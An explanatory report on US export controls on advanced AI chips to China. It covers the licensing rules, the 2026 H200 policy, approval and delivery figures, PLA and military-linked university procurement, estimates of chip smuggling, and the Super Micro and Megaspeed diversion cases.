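# Do US export controls keep advanced AI chips away from China's military?

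## What do the controls forbid, and what do they now allow?

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence for the export of its most powerful AI chips to China. One stated purpose is to keep the chips from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. For three years the rules mostly grew stricter. In January 2026 the US government created a legal way to export the Nvidia H200 to China, although it is more capable than the chips the first rule blocked.

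An AI chip is a processor that carries out huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. An AI model consists largely of billions of numbers, and both training it (adjusting those numbers on data) and running it (inference) mainly involve multiplying them. The chip also has to fetch numbers from memory quickly and exchange results with other chips, because training a large model takes thousands of chips wired together. Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, and its smaller rival AMD design such chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of them.

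Armed forces want advanced AI chips for sorting satellite and drone images, steering unmanned vehicles, translating intercepted messages and simulating weapons. The same chips also serve civilian uses. A rule that stopped only sales to the PLA would depend on knowing where every chip ended up, so the controls cover China as a whole. For the same reason, most available figures, including nearly all those below, describe China as a whole and not its military.

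Restricted chips may not go to China without a US licence. To get one, the seller applies to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, and names the chip, quantity, buyer and use. BIS and other agencies then decide, starting from a review policy set by the rules. The policy may be a "presumption of denial", which means they refuse unless the applicant makes an exceptional case, or "case-by-case review", which has no default answer. A licence permits sales up to a set quantity but doesn't require anyone to buy or ship anything. The licence requirement also covers chips made abroad with American technology, which is how BIS can regulate chips shipped from a factory in Taiwan.

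### The chip, the buyer and the factory

Some controls set technical thresholds for chips and apply to every buyer in China. Others depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names organisations that may not receive controlled US goods without a licence, which BIS usually refuses. The military end-use rules apply whether or not a buyer is listed. They cover the armed forces, intelligence bodies and anyone else whose work supports military uses, provided the exporter knows or should know this about the buyer.

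A list of names becomes less effective if Commerce doesn't keep it current. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained in July 2026 that Commerce had added no Chinese company since the previous October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Reuters, in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips to China* (2026), also cited two people who said that Commerce, to avoid escalating tensions with Beijing, had held off listing the AI company DeepSeek, the memory maker ChangXin and more than 100 other firms flagged as security risks. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, answered that enforcing the existing list mattered too.

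The controls also leave a gap for subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to affiliates of listed companies, but it suspended the change that November. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension to 10 January 2027. Until then, a subsidiary is not restricted merely because a listed company owns it.

Rules on chipmaking equipment are aimed at the longer term. They restrict the machines, parts and software that Chinese factories would need to make substitutes for Nvidia's chips. BIS introduced them with the chip rules in October 2022 and has widened them several times, notably in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), which it published alongside a large batch of Entity List additions. The equipment rules don't restrict chips that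 TSMC has already made, but they affect how much Chinese buyers need them.

### From the A100 to the H200

The rule of 7 October 2022 covered chips that exceeded thresholds for both arithmetic speed and the speed of the links between chips. Nvidia's A100 and H100 exceeded both, so Nvidia made the A800 and H800, close copies with slower links, and sold those to China legally. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) closed the gap by dropping link speed as a criterion.

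Since then, the controls have depended mainly on a chip's total processing performance (TPP), which is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The 2023 limit was 4,800, with lower limits for chips that pack their computing power densely.

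Nvidia designed another chip to fit within the limits. The H20 has a TPP of about 2,400, roughly 15% of the H100's, but its memory is faster, which makes it better at running models than one would expect from its TPP. In April 2025 the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence as well. In July it reversed itself and promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* reports that some former officials were uneasy because they saw the government bargaining over national security decisions to get trade concessions or revenue.

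The larger change came on 8 December 2025, when President Trump announced that approved customers in China could buy the H200. It matches the H100 in TPP, which gives it more than six times the H20's arithmetic speed, and it has more and faster memory than the H100. Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, objected in a letter to the Commerce Secretary that China might gain millions of chips generations ahead of its own. Kessler defended the change in BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), saying that controlled sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

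The legal text is BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force since 15 January. It moves chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. The H200 and AMD's MI325X fit under that ceiling; Nvidia's newer Blackwell data-centre chips do not. Several of the conditions protect American customers more than American security:

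- Exports may not delay any order from a US customer or take up factory capacity that would otherwise serve one.
- The computing power of a given chip model sold to China may not exceed half of what US customers have received of the same model.
- An independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment and confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application states.

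Other conditions do concern the military. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for a military end user and that no such user will get remote access to them over a network. The buyer must describe how it screens its customers, and the exporter must give BIS a list of intended remote users in China and seven other countries. A cloud company that receives the chips may not give military users access to models trained on those chips.

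Nearly all of this depends on written statements from the seller and the Chinese buyer. BIS reserves the right to check by any method, but none of the certifications requires anyone to confirm where a chip is after delivery, and the laboratory test measures only how powerful the chip is. An exporter could meet every condition in good faith and still supply a buyer who passes the chips on.

The favourable policy is also narrow, covering only exports from the United States to users located in China or Macau. The presumption of denial remains for a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia, for example, so the same company has a better chance of getting a licence at home than abroad. Because the chips come from Taiwan, they must enter the United States before they can be exported from it. The government collects its share when they enter, through a 25% import duty imposed by a proclamation of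 14 January, which Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports of Certain Advanced Computing Commodities to China and Macau* (2026) discusses alongside the BIS rule. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so an import duty was legally safer.

The newest rule tightens the controls again, this time on remote access to chips. Since 19 November 2026, exporters anywhere have needed a licence for restricted chips if they know that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million. That is about 760 H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses chips of different strength as a number of H100s. The rule also adds licence requirements for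 Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion (the redirection of lawfully sold chips to buyers or countries without a licence). It removes most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme from January 2025 that the Trump administration had never enforced.

### Approved is not shipped

On the same day, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, published licensing records that the government normally keeps confidential. Companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information* (2026), and BIS had approved 879,868, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). The approvals date from December 2025 through May 2026, as Reuters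 reported in Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026), and include 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for the carmaker BYD.

All four of those buyers appear on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies. That list mainly restricts the Defense Department's own contracts. It is separate from the Entity List, and a company on it can still receive a licence. The Pentagon added some of the buyers only after BIS had approved their purchases, as Inquisitr notes, citing Bloomberg Law. Still, the Pentagon alleges that these companies have military ties, while the Commerce Department accepts a certificate that the chips are not for a military end user, so the two departments evidently define "military" differently. The 272,000 figure is the number of chips approved for sale to the four companies,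 not the number the PLA has obtained.

The New York Times looked for two smaller companies with approval to buy H200s and found empty offices, in buildings whose receptionists did not know them. Executives of these companies often had links to other firms under US sanctions for supplying the Chinese military, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips have empty offices* (2026). This suggests weak screening, since visiting an address is about the simplest check there is, but it does not show that either firm received chips or passed anything to the PLA. Haste may be part of the explanation. Three people told The Information, for *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up H200 approvals. Mast's committee also alleges that Nvidia asked to use "possible chip-smuggling fronts"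 as intermediaries.

Deliveries ran far behind approvals. On 14 July 2026, some weeks after the last of these approvals, Kessler told the committee that "very few" H200s had gone to China. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) quotes him as calling the quantity "trivial". Sales then picked up, and on 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper-generation chips, which include the H200, in the quarter to 25 October. The company had since stopped shipping them, Reuters reported in *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (AsiaOne, 2026). Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

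Nvidia has not said how many chips the $2.4 billion represents. At $25,000 to $35,000 each, a plausible range for an H200, it would be about 70,000 to 100,000 chips, or roughly a tenth of what BIS had approved. That fits reasonably well with another Reuters report, AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), in which one source said recent deliveries to several large internet companies were about 10,000 H200s each.

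It fits badly with that report's main claim that some 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong. That many chips would be worth $15 billion or more. Perhaps Nvidia had not yet booked the sales, or perhaps the two anonymous sources overestimated the number. The difference matters because US export law treats Hong Kong as part of China. If the chips are there, most of those approved may already be physically outside American jurisdiction, regardless of how many have reached the mainland.

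### Beijing's own limits

If the chips are in Hong Kong, the American rules are not keeping them there. China's government has discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips since the H20 went back on sale. In late July 2025, about two weeks after Washington's reversal, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security flaws in the H20, and officials then urged companies to avoid it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter to October 2025.

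Beijing has limited purchases of the H200 more than it has blocked them. AsiaOne cites a July report by The Information that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could buy limited quantities for training models, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in all, and should favour Chinese processors for inference. Beijing wants to reduce dependence on American technology, but the companies seem to want as many Nvidia chips as they can get. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have reportedly ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500, a weaker chip that complies with the export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion.

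So the low H200 figures are weak evidence of how well the US controls work. In 2026 Washington approved about 880,000 chips, and Beijing may have been willing to admit fewer than a quarter of them. If Beijing let in more, imports could rise several-fold without a new American decision, unless Nvidia's halt continues. Blackwell chips differ because the US still prohibits their direct sale.

### What would count as working

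People who disagree about the controls often judge them by different standards. The strictest is denial, which means that the PLA gets no restricted chips and a single confirmed delivery counts as a failure. The January rule follows this standard, since it allows no military end users. Almost any control on a small, valuable object will eventually fail by this standard, and military-linked universities have published tenders (requests for suppliers to bid) for H200s, which at least shows that such buyers are trying to get them.

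A second standard is scarcity, which the controls meet if too few chips get through to matter. Kessler appealed to this standard when he called the shipments trivial, although he was speaking of China as a whole. *Even Limited Sales of High-End Chips to Chinese Buyers Pose a Serious Risk* (2026), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, rejects that defence. Who is right depends on how much computing power a military task needs. A few hundred chips would be negligible for training a leading language model but ample for many kinds of image recognition.

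The most modest standard is that the military gets the chips later and at a higher price than it would have without the controls. Market prices offer at least some evidence on this. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, and more than 20 million for a server with Blackwell chips, according to one of Reuters's sources in AsiaOne. These prices are for any Chinese buyer, and Beijing's rationing must account for some of the rise in the H200 price. A military laboratory with a state budget may also be less deterred by high prices than a start-up.

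## Has China's military obtained restricted Nvidia chips, and does it need them?

PLA units have been asking for restricted Nvidia chips in public documents for years, and some have awarded contracts for them. Universities that do research for the defence industry have reported buying small numbers of them. None of the main studies traces a restricted chip to a PLA unit, though some have probably arrived.

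Almost all the evidence comes from procurement records. Chinese public bodies, including many military units, publish a tender, choose a bidder and announce the award. The buyer later inspects the goods and signs an acceptance record, which rarely becomes public. A tender shows only that a buyer wanted the chips, and an award shows that a supplier promised them at a stated price. Proving possession requires a delivery or acceptance record, or equivalent evidence such as a research paper that lists the hardware used.

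An award is still fairly good evidence. Chinese law requires procurement agencies to verify that a supplier can fulfil an order before they announce the winner, according to the Reuters report *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (Baptista, 2026). But a count of public tenders may include chips that never arrived, and it may miss others because the PLA presumably keeps its most sensitive purchases out of public databases.

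### Requests and contracts from PLA units

The earliest large study is *Silicon Twist*, published in 2022 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). CSET researchers searched 66,000 purchase records that PLA units and state-owned defence companies had published in 2020. They found 24 contracts for 97 AI chips, nearly all designed by American companies. Seven Chinese intermediaries supplied the chips, none of them on a US restriction list.

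These are awards, so they are stronger evidence than tenders. But they predate the chip controls by about two years, and CSET concluded that probably none of the chips needed an export licence. They therefore show military demand, but not evasion of the controls. CSET also searched for awards for Chinese-designed AI chips and reported finding none, which provides a baseline for judging later claims that the PLA has switched to domestic hardware.

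A newer paper from the same centre, McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, counts hundreds of PLA requests for advanced American AI hardware between 2023 and 2026, while the controls were in force. In May 2025 a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen H100s to do electromagnetic and infrared modelling with two Chinese language models. In July 2025 another tender was for a server with H20s for a simulation system, three months after Washington began requiring a licence for that chip.

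In a third request, from July 2024, a PLA unit sought remote access to ten million core-hours on a supercomputer from a supplier able to provide Nvidia V100 or A100 chips. McFaul and Bresnick treat this as a request for controlled hardware. That is debatable, because a supplier could have met the chip requirement with only V100s, which date from 2017 and have a TPP of about 2,000, well below the American limit of 4,800.

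McFaul and Bresnick put these cases under the heading "The PLA is acquiring advanced U.S. chips". But the cases are tenders, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot assess the scale of the PLA's use from their documents.

The largest count of named chips comes from WireScreen, a company that sells data on Chinese businesses. Its *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026) announced an analysis of more than 3,800 military and government procurement records from 2019 to 2025. More than 540 of them name a chip model. The A100 appears in 177, the A800 in 70, the H100 in 58 and the H800 in 17.

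Those four chips account for 322 records, so about 220 others name different models, which may or may not have been restricted. Nvidia launched the A100 in 2020 and could export it freely until the autumn of 2022, so some of the 177 A100 records probably date from when the chip was still legal to sell to China. WireScreen places the 70 A800 records within the roughly twelve months when that chip was legal. The 58 H100 records most clearly involve a restricted chip, because the H100 came onto the market just as the controls began and has needed a licence ever since.

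The verb in WireScreen's title goes further than the records support. The Wire China, a business magazine that covered the same records, wrote that they do not indicate whether export-controlled items ultimately reached the military. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips* has a similar problem, since its text describes some 500 instances in which units tried to get the chips.

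WireScreen's title says "has been acquiring", which is probably true of some chips, but it presents a reasonable inference as if the records had established it. Military units kept awarding contracts for years, which they would be unlikely to do if suppliers never delivered. The history of one supplier, Sitonholy, also supports the inference. In 2022 the company, then an "elite partner" of Nvidia, won a 780,000-yuan contract to supply accelerators to a PLA cyber unit in Guangdong. The records don't show whether it delivered, according to The Wire China, but in 2024 the Commerce Department sanctioned the company for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernisation. That government allegation concerns the company's business in general and doesn't confirm this delivery.

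WireScreen also found failed tenders and supplier shortages. A pattern of failed tenders suggests that the controls made the chips harder to get, although a single tender can fail for ordinary reasons, such as too few bidders. Costello (2026), who wrote the WireScreen report, concludes in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls* that the controls caused friction and shortages without stopping military access.

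Two of WireScreen's contracts are much larger than the rest of the evidence would suggest. The National University of Defense Technology, a PLA institution on the Entity List since 2015, awarded 396 million yuan (about $55 million) for a cluster of 474 computers. If each held eight accelerators, a common arrangement, the cluster would contain nearly 3,800. WireScreen's announcement doesn't give the chip model or the date, so the purchase could be the most important case in the collection or irrelevant to the controls.

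The other is a contract for remote access. The PLA's Joint Logistics Support Force awarded Paratera, a Chinese company that pools and resells computing power, a framework contract worth 20 million yuan for GPU time. At 10 yuan per chip-hour, a price that Baptista found in another Chinese contract for H800s, that would pay for about 230 chips running non-stop for a year. The military would send its work to a commercial data centre and get the results back without any chip crossing a border or entering a military site. A framework contract usually sets terms for later orders, so the PLA may have used much less than the full amount.

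### Universities with military ties

The evidence of completed purchases is better for universities, but it is less clear that these buyers are military. Most attention has gone to the "Seven Sons of National Defense", seven universities with close ties to the defence industry, all of which are on the Entity List. In 2019, 26% of employed graduates of Northwestern Polytechnical University and 24% of those of Beihang University worked for defence contractors, according to The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA*. But the universities are not military academies, and a Beihang graduate told the magazine that defence contracts made up a small fraction of the university's work. Supplying a restricted chip to one of these universities probably breaks American rules, but the chip may be used only for civilian research.

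In April 2024 Reuters published a review of tender documents from Chinese institutions. It found that ten universities and research institutes had obtained advanced Nvidia chips inside servers after Washington tightened the rules in November 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Semiconductors Export Blocked by China*. That figure describes Chinese research in general, not the PLA. Neil Sahota, an AI adviser to the United Nations, suggested in IT Brew's *Chinese universities bought banned AI chips* (2024) that the chips might have entered China before the ban. Nvidia has described the chips in such records as "second-hand".

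Old stock was a plausible explanation in 2024 and still is for some purchases. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese universities performing military research acquired Super Micro servers* recounts a March 2026 Reuters report that two of the Seven Sons had bought A100s in servers made by Super Micro, an American company. US prosecutors have charged Super Micro's co-founder with smuggling. Baptista found two further purchases that year.

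| Buyer | Date | Chips | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbin Institute of Technology | July 2025 | 8 A100 | Tom's Hardware |
| Beihang University | March 2026 | 4 A100 | Tom's Hardware |
| Beihang University | April 2026 | 4 A800 | Baptista |
| Northwestern Polytechnical University | October 2026 | 2 H200 | Baptista |

That is 18 chips, 16 of which could have been in China since before they needed a licence. The other two are H200s, which Nvidia began delivering in 2024, when the controls already covered them. The US opened a legal route for selling H200s to China only in January 2026. That route excludes listed universities, and a Chinese reseller needs a licence to pass the chips on to one. So if the university received genuine H200s, somebody either smuggled them or diverted them from a licensed shipment. The record doesn't show which, and EconoTimes' *Chinese University on U.S. Entity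 List Names Supplier* (2026) notes that it doesn't confirm delivery either.

The buyer was the university's management school, an unlikely place for missile research. It agreed to pay 437,350 yuan (about $61,500) per chip, roughly double the usual price.

The university's cybersecurity school got a much better deal by renting. In January 2026 it awarded two contracts, each giving it seven months' access to a server with eight H200s for about 441,000 yuan, little more than the price of one H200. Hardly any licensed H200s had reached China by then, so unless the server was abroad, the supplier was almost certainly using chips that had entered without a licence. The stated purposes were fine-tuning (adapting an existing model with extra training) and reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results).

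In June 2026, Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs* identified at least seven universities with military or defence ties that were seeking H200s, including this cybersecurity school. Bloomberg could not tell whether any had obtained the chips and found no evidence of export violations. Baptista's records suggest that this school did obtain them, although a signed contract does not prove delivery.

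Reuters reported in December 2025, in *How Chinese entities are already using Nvidia's powerful H200 AI chips*, that the PLA Air Force Medical University had issued a tender for eight H200s to train language models for medical research and biosurveillance. The only confirmed users in the article were civilian. A professor at Beijing Jiaotong University advertised a laboratory with eight H200s, and researchers at several civilian institutions stated in a paper that they had used four. These cases show that H200s were in China before any were legal there, but they aren't evidence about the PLA.

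Other counts also suggest a modest scale. In its *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), C4ADS, a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit networks, reported finding 56 restricted chips in university and institute contracts over about six months. In November 2026 CNN reported that at least six blacklisted universities had disclosed purchases of restricted chips, including two with known military ties that had done so within the previous few months, according to Political Wire's *Blacklisted Chinese Universities Procured Nvidia Chips* (2026).

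Some of the suppliers belong to Nvidia's partner network. The Wire China found that 23 partners, around a fifth of those in China, had won bids since 2022 from listed or military-affiliated buyers, including one PLA unit. But many of the deals may have involved no Nvidia products, and one partner, Shandong Yiran, told the magazine that its military contracts had involved none. Nvidia replied that any firm may join the network and that membership doesn't mean a firm receives chips from Nvidia.

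### What eight chips can do

Nearly all these purchases are tiny compared with the tens of thousands of chips a leading AI company uses, but not every military task needs that many.

Password cracking needs very few chips. WireScreen found that in January 2024 a PLA cyber unit sought servers with A100-class chips that could run hashcat, a popular cracking program. The program guesses a password, scrambles the guess with the same formula the target system uses, and checks whether the result matches the target's scrambled password. Each guess is independent, so the chips don't need to exchange data, and eight chips work eight times as fast as one. Ordinary gaming cards can also run the program.

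Physical simulation is harder to divide among chips. To model the air around a wing, a program splits the space into millions of cells and updates each one using its neighbours' values, so the chips must keep communicating. Even so, when Northwestern Polytechnical University contracted for structural and fluid simulations in April 2026, it asked for at least 24 A100s, which would fill three servers.

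Running a language model mostly requires enough memory to hold it. One of the models the PLA laboratory named in its request for sixteen H100s has 70 billion parameters, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two chips can hold the model and sixteen could run several copies.

Training takes far more arithmetic. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Fine-tuning that 70-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens therefore takes about 4 × 10²⁰ operations. If each chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, a realistic rate for an H100 or H200, eight chips finish in a day and a half. Training a leading model from scratch might take 5 × 10²⁵ operations, which would take the same eight chips about 500 years, or 20,000 chips ten weeks.

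So the military buyers in these records could not train a leading model, but they could adapt an existing one. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, told Bloomberg that a single eight-chip server is enough to adapt a top Chinese model for autonomous weapons development or cyber operations. This is a problem for the scarcity standard, because controls can plausibly keep a buyer from getting 20,000 chips, but keeping anyone from getting eight is much harder.

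### Does the PLA need Nvidia?

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips and that China doesn't need them to build its military. A company spokesperson told Bloomberg that China has "more than enough domestic chips for all of its military applications", and compared the PLA depending on Nvidia to the American military using Chinese technology.

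China's military has some reason to avoid Nvidia's chips. An army that depends on an enemy's hardware risks losing its supply in a war, and Beijing has publicly accused Nvidia's chips of having security flaws. Many of the PLA tenders that McFaul and Bresnick examined require domestic technology, a change from 2020, when CSET could find no military awards for Chinese AI chips. Some military AI doesn't need advanced chips from anyone. Bresnick, who favours stricter controls, concedes this in *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (2026) for several applications, particularly in computer vision, which includes picking out targets in images.

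But a requirement for domestic technology does not always exclude Nvidia chips. WireScreen found that military units often sought servers from approved Chinese brands such as Sugon or Inspur with Nvidia accelerators inside, so the purchase would look domestic on paper. Requests for American chips have continued under the controls, despite the extra cost and official pressure to buy Chinese. The tenders are evidence that particular units wanted Nvidia chips, even if a prudent army would avoid them, as Nvidia argues.

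Convenience probably explains much of the PLA's interest in Nvidia chips. Researchers have written a great deal of scientific and AI software for them, and moving it to Huawei's chips takes time. Deng also expects fine-tuning to run significantly faster on H200s than on Chinese chips. But most of the tasks in these tenders need so few chips that the PLA could probably do them on domestic ones, though more slowly and with more trouble. Huang is therefore probably right that the PLA could manage without buying Nvidia chips, at least for work on this scale, but he is wrong if he means that it isn't interested in them.

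### Civilian models in military hands

The PLA doesn't have to own a large cluster to benefit from one. Chinese companies train models on thousands of chips, and several, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, publish the models' parameters for anyone to download. A military unit can then run or fine-tune a model on a few chips of its own, which may be Chinese-made.

China's military has sought to use DeepSeek's models for several purposes. In August 2025 a PLA unit requested a DeepSeek-based system for translation, document writing, flight-path analysis and image comparison, according to McFaul and Bresnick. Another tender called for a DeepSeek-enabled command system for a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province wanted to connect DeepSeek and other models to a cyber range, a closed network for practising attacks and defence, with functions that included "intelligent penetration". A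 fourth request concerned propaganda and "psychological attack".

These are also only tenders, and none of them shows that a system worked or entered service. But delivery is easier to explain here, because the model is free to download and doesn't have to be smuggled in.

DeepSeek developed R1, the model that made it famous in early 2025, for Nvidia's H800, a chip that was legal to export to China until October 2023. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to 'Co-Design' DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* describes a letter in which Moolenaar alleged that Nvidia's engineers helped DeepSeek get more performance from the chip. Even a perfectly enforced ban on sales to the PLA would therefore not have prevented the military from using a model that American chips helped make possible.

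McFaul and Bresnick infer that slowing China's civilian AI companies will also slow the PLA. How much depends on whether military users need the newest models. Last year's model may do nearly as well at translating documents, while planning a cyberattack or coordinating drones may benefit from every improvement. Chip controls also don't prevent distillation, the technique of training a model on another model's outputs, which DeepSeek and other Chinese companies have reportedly done with American models. Bresnick therefore describes the controls as a delaying tactic that gives the Pentagon time.

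The January 2026 rule limits military access to models trained on licensed chips. Those limits might work for a model that a company keeps on its own servers, but once a company publishes a model's parameters, a PLA unit can download them without asking for access.

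## How much restricted computing power reaches China, and by what routes?

Smugglers had probably moved several hundred thousand restricted chips into China by the end of 2025, and Chinese companies also rent such chips from data centres abroad. The estimates below cover all Chinese users and do not separate out the military's share. Most of the chips presumably went to technology companies.

The most detailed estimate comes from *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. It puts the total smuggled into China through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is about a third of all AI computing power in China and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggling would have supplied most of China's AI computing power.

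### Two ways to count smuggled chips

Epoch's first method was to list the cases from 2024 and 2025 in which prosecutors or journalists alleged that chips had gone missing or been redirected, leaving out attempts that had clearly failed. These cases involve about 157,000 chips, equivalent in computing power to about 282,000 H100s. Two cases, Super Micro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the total. Courts have tested few of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China.

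The list also omits undetected diversion. To correct for this, Epoch divides the total by a detection rate, the share of all diversion that has been detected. Dividing 282,000 by a rate of 80% gives about 350,000 H100-equivalents, while 25% gives 1.1 million and 10% gives 2.8 million. Epoch's central rate is about 25%, based partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. It doesn't go lower, as one might for drug smuggling, because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier shipments. That is sensible, but the rate is still a guess by analogy, and it affects the result more than anything else.

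Epoch's own median for this method is only about 530,000, because it discounts the allegations before scaling them up. It assumes that between half and all of the Super Micro servers reached China, and between none and all of the 50,000 chips apparently missing from Megaspeed. It then subtracts roughly another 20% for inaccurate reporting. Using the midpoints of those ranges reduces 282,000 to about 150,000, and dividing by 25% gives about 610,000. The remaining difference between 610,000 and 530,000 arises because Epoch draws every input at random many times, and the median of the results need not match a calculation from midpoints.

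The second method estimates sales by dealers inside China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers advertise them. Epoch multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells in a year. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips. It then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass the dealers. This gives a median estimate of about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

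The two results are close, but they aren't independent, because both rely on a handful of newspaper investigations and five cases appear on both lists. The Financial Times found that dealers had sold more than $1 billion of restricted chips between April and July 2025, and some of those may be the same chips that were in the Super Micro servers.

Earlier estimates were lower. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk then extended the estimate to 2025. Epoch compares the medians both in chips and in H100-equivalents:

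| Estimate | Year | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 | 103,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 159,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2025 | 216,000 | 312,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 480,000 |

Epoch's chip counts are 24% to 30% higher than those of CNAS and ChinaTalk, but its estimate of computing power is more than 50% higher. The gap in computing power is larger because Epoch assumes that smugglers moved fewer old A100s in 2024 and more Blackwell chips in 2025, and one Blackwell B200 does more than twice the arithmetic of an H100. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch modelled its dealer calculation on CNAS's, so a mistake in CNAS's original assumptions could affect all three estimates.

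### The Super Micro case

In March 2026 US prosecutors charged three men with conspiring to divert servers made by Super Micro, the American company whose machines two military-linked universities had bought. According to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, the indictment alleges that Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the company, and Ruei-Tsang Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, directed a Southeast Asian company to order servers that were really for customers in China. The third man, Ting-Wei Sun, was a broker. Prosecutors allege that the servers typically went from the United States to Taiwan and then to Southeast Asia, where the buyer had them repackaged and sent to China with false paperwork.

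News reports usually value the scheme at $2.5 billion, which is what the Southeast Asian company spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. The prosecutors allege that most of these servers went to China, but they give a dollar value only for those diverted during a few weeks in April and May 2025, which they put at $510 million or more.

Sun pleaded guilty to four counts on 8 October 2026, including conspiracy to violate export controls, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). His sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, according to Constantin's *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (2026). Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says its current senior leaders didn't know of the scheme.

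Sun's plea leaves little doubt that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish how many servers reached China or what Liaw did. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't identify any Chinese customers, so it doesn't show whether any were military.

### Megaspeed

The evidence against Megaspeed is weaker, although the company has had far more publicity. The Singapore cloud company was incorporated in 2015 as 7Road International, according to AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). From 2022 to 2025 it imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, reportedly more than any other company in Southeast Asia. C4ADS traced its ownership and found multiple ultimate owners who "may have ties" to China. Since 2023, any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent has needed a licence for restricted chips wherever it installs them, so Megaspeed's ownership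 could determine whether some of its imports were lawful.

Bloomberg counted at least 136,000 Nvidia chips among the imports, while Nvidia found the equivalent of about 86,000 when it inventoried Megaspeed's sites. The difference is the 50,000 chips in Epoch's list. Some may have gone to China, but they could also have been in storage or at sites the inventory missed, so Epoch allows that none may have been smuggled.

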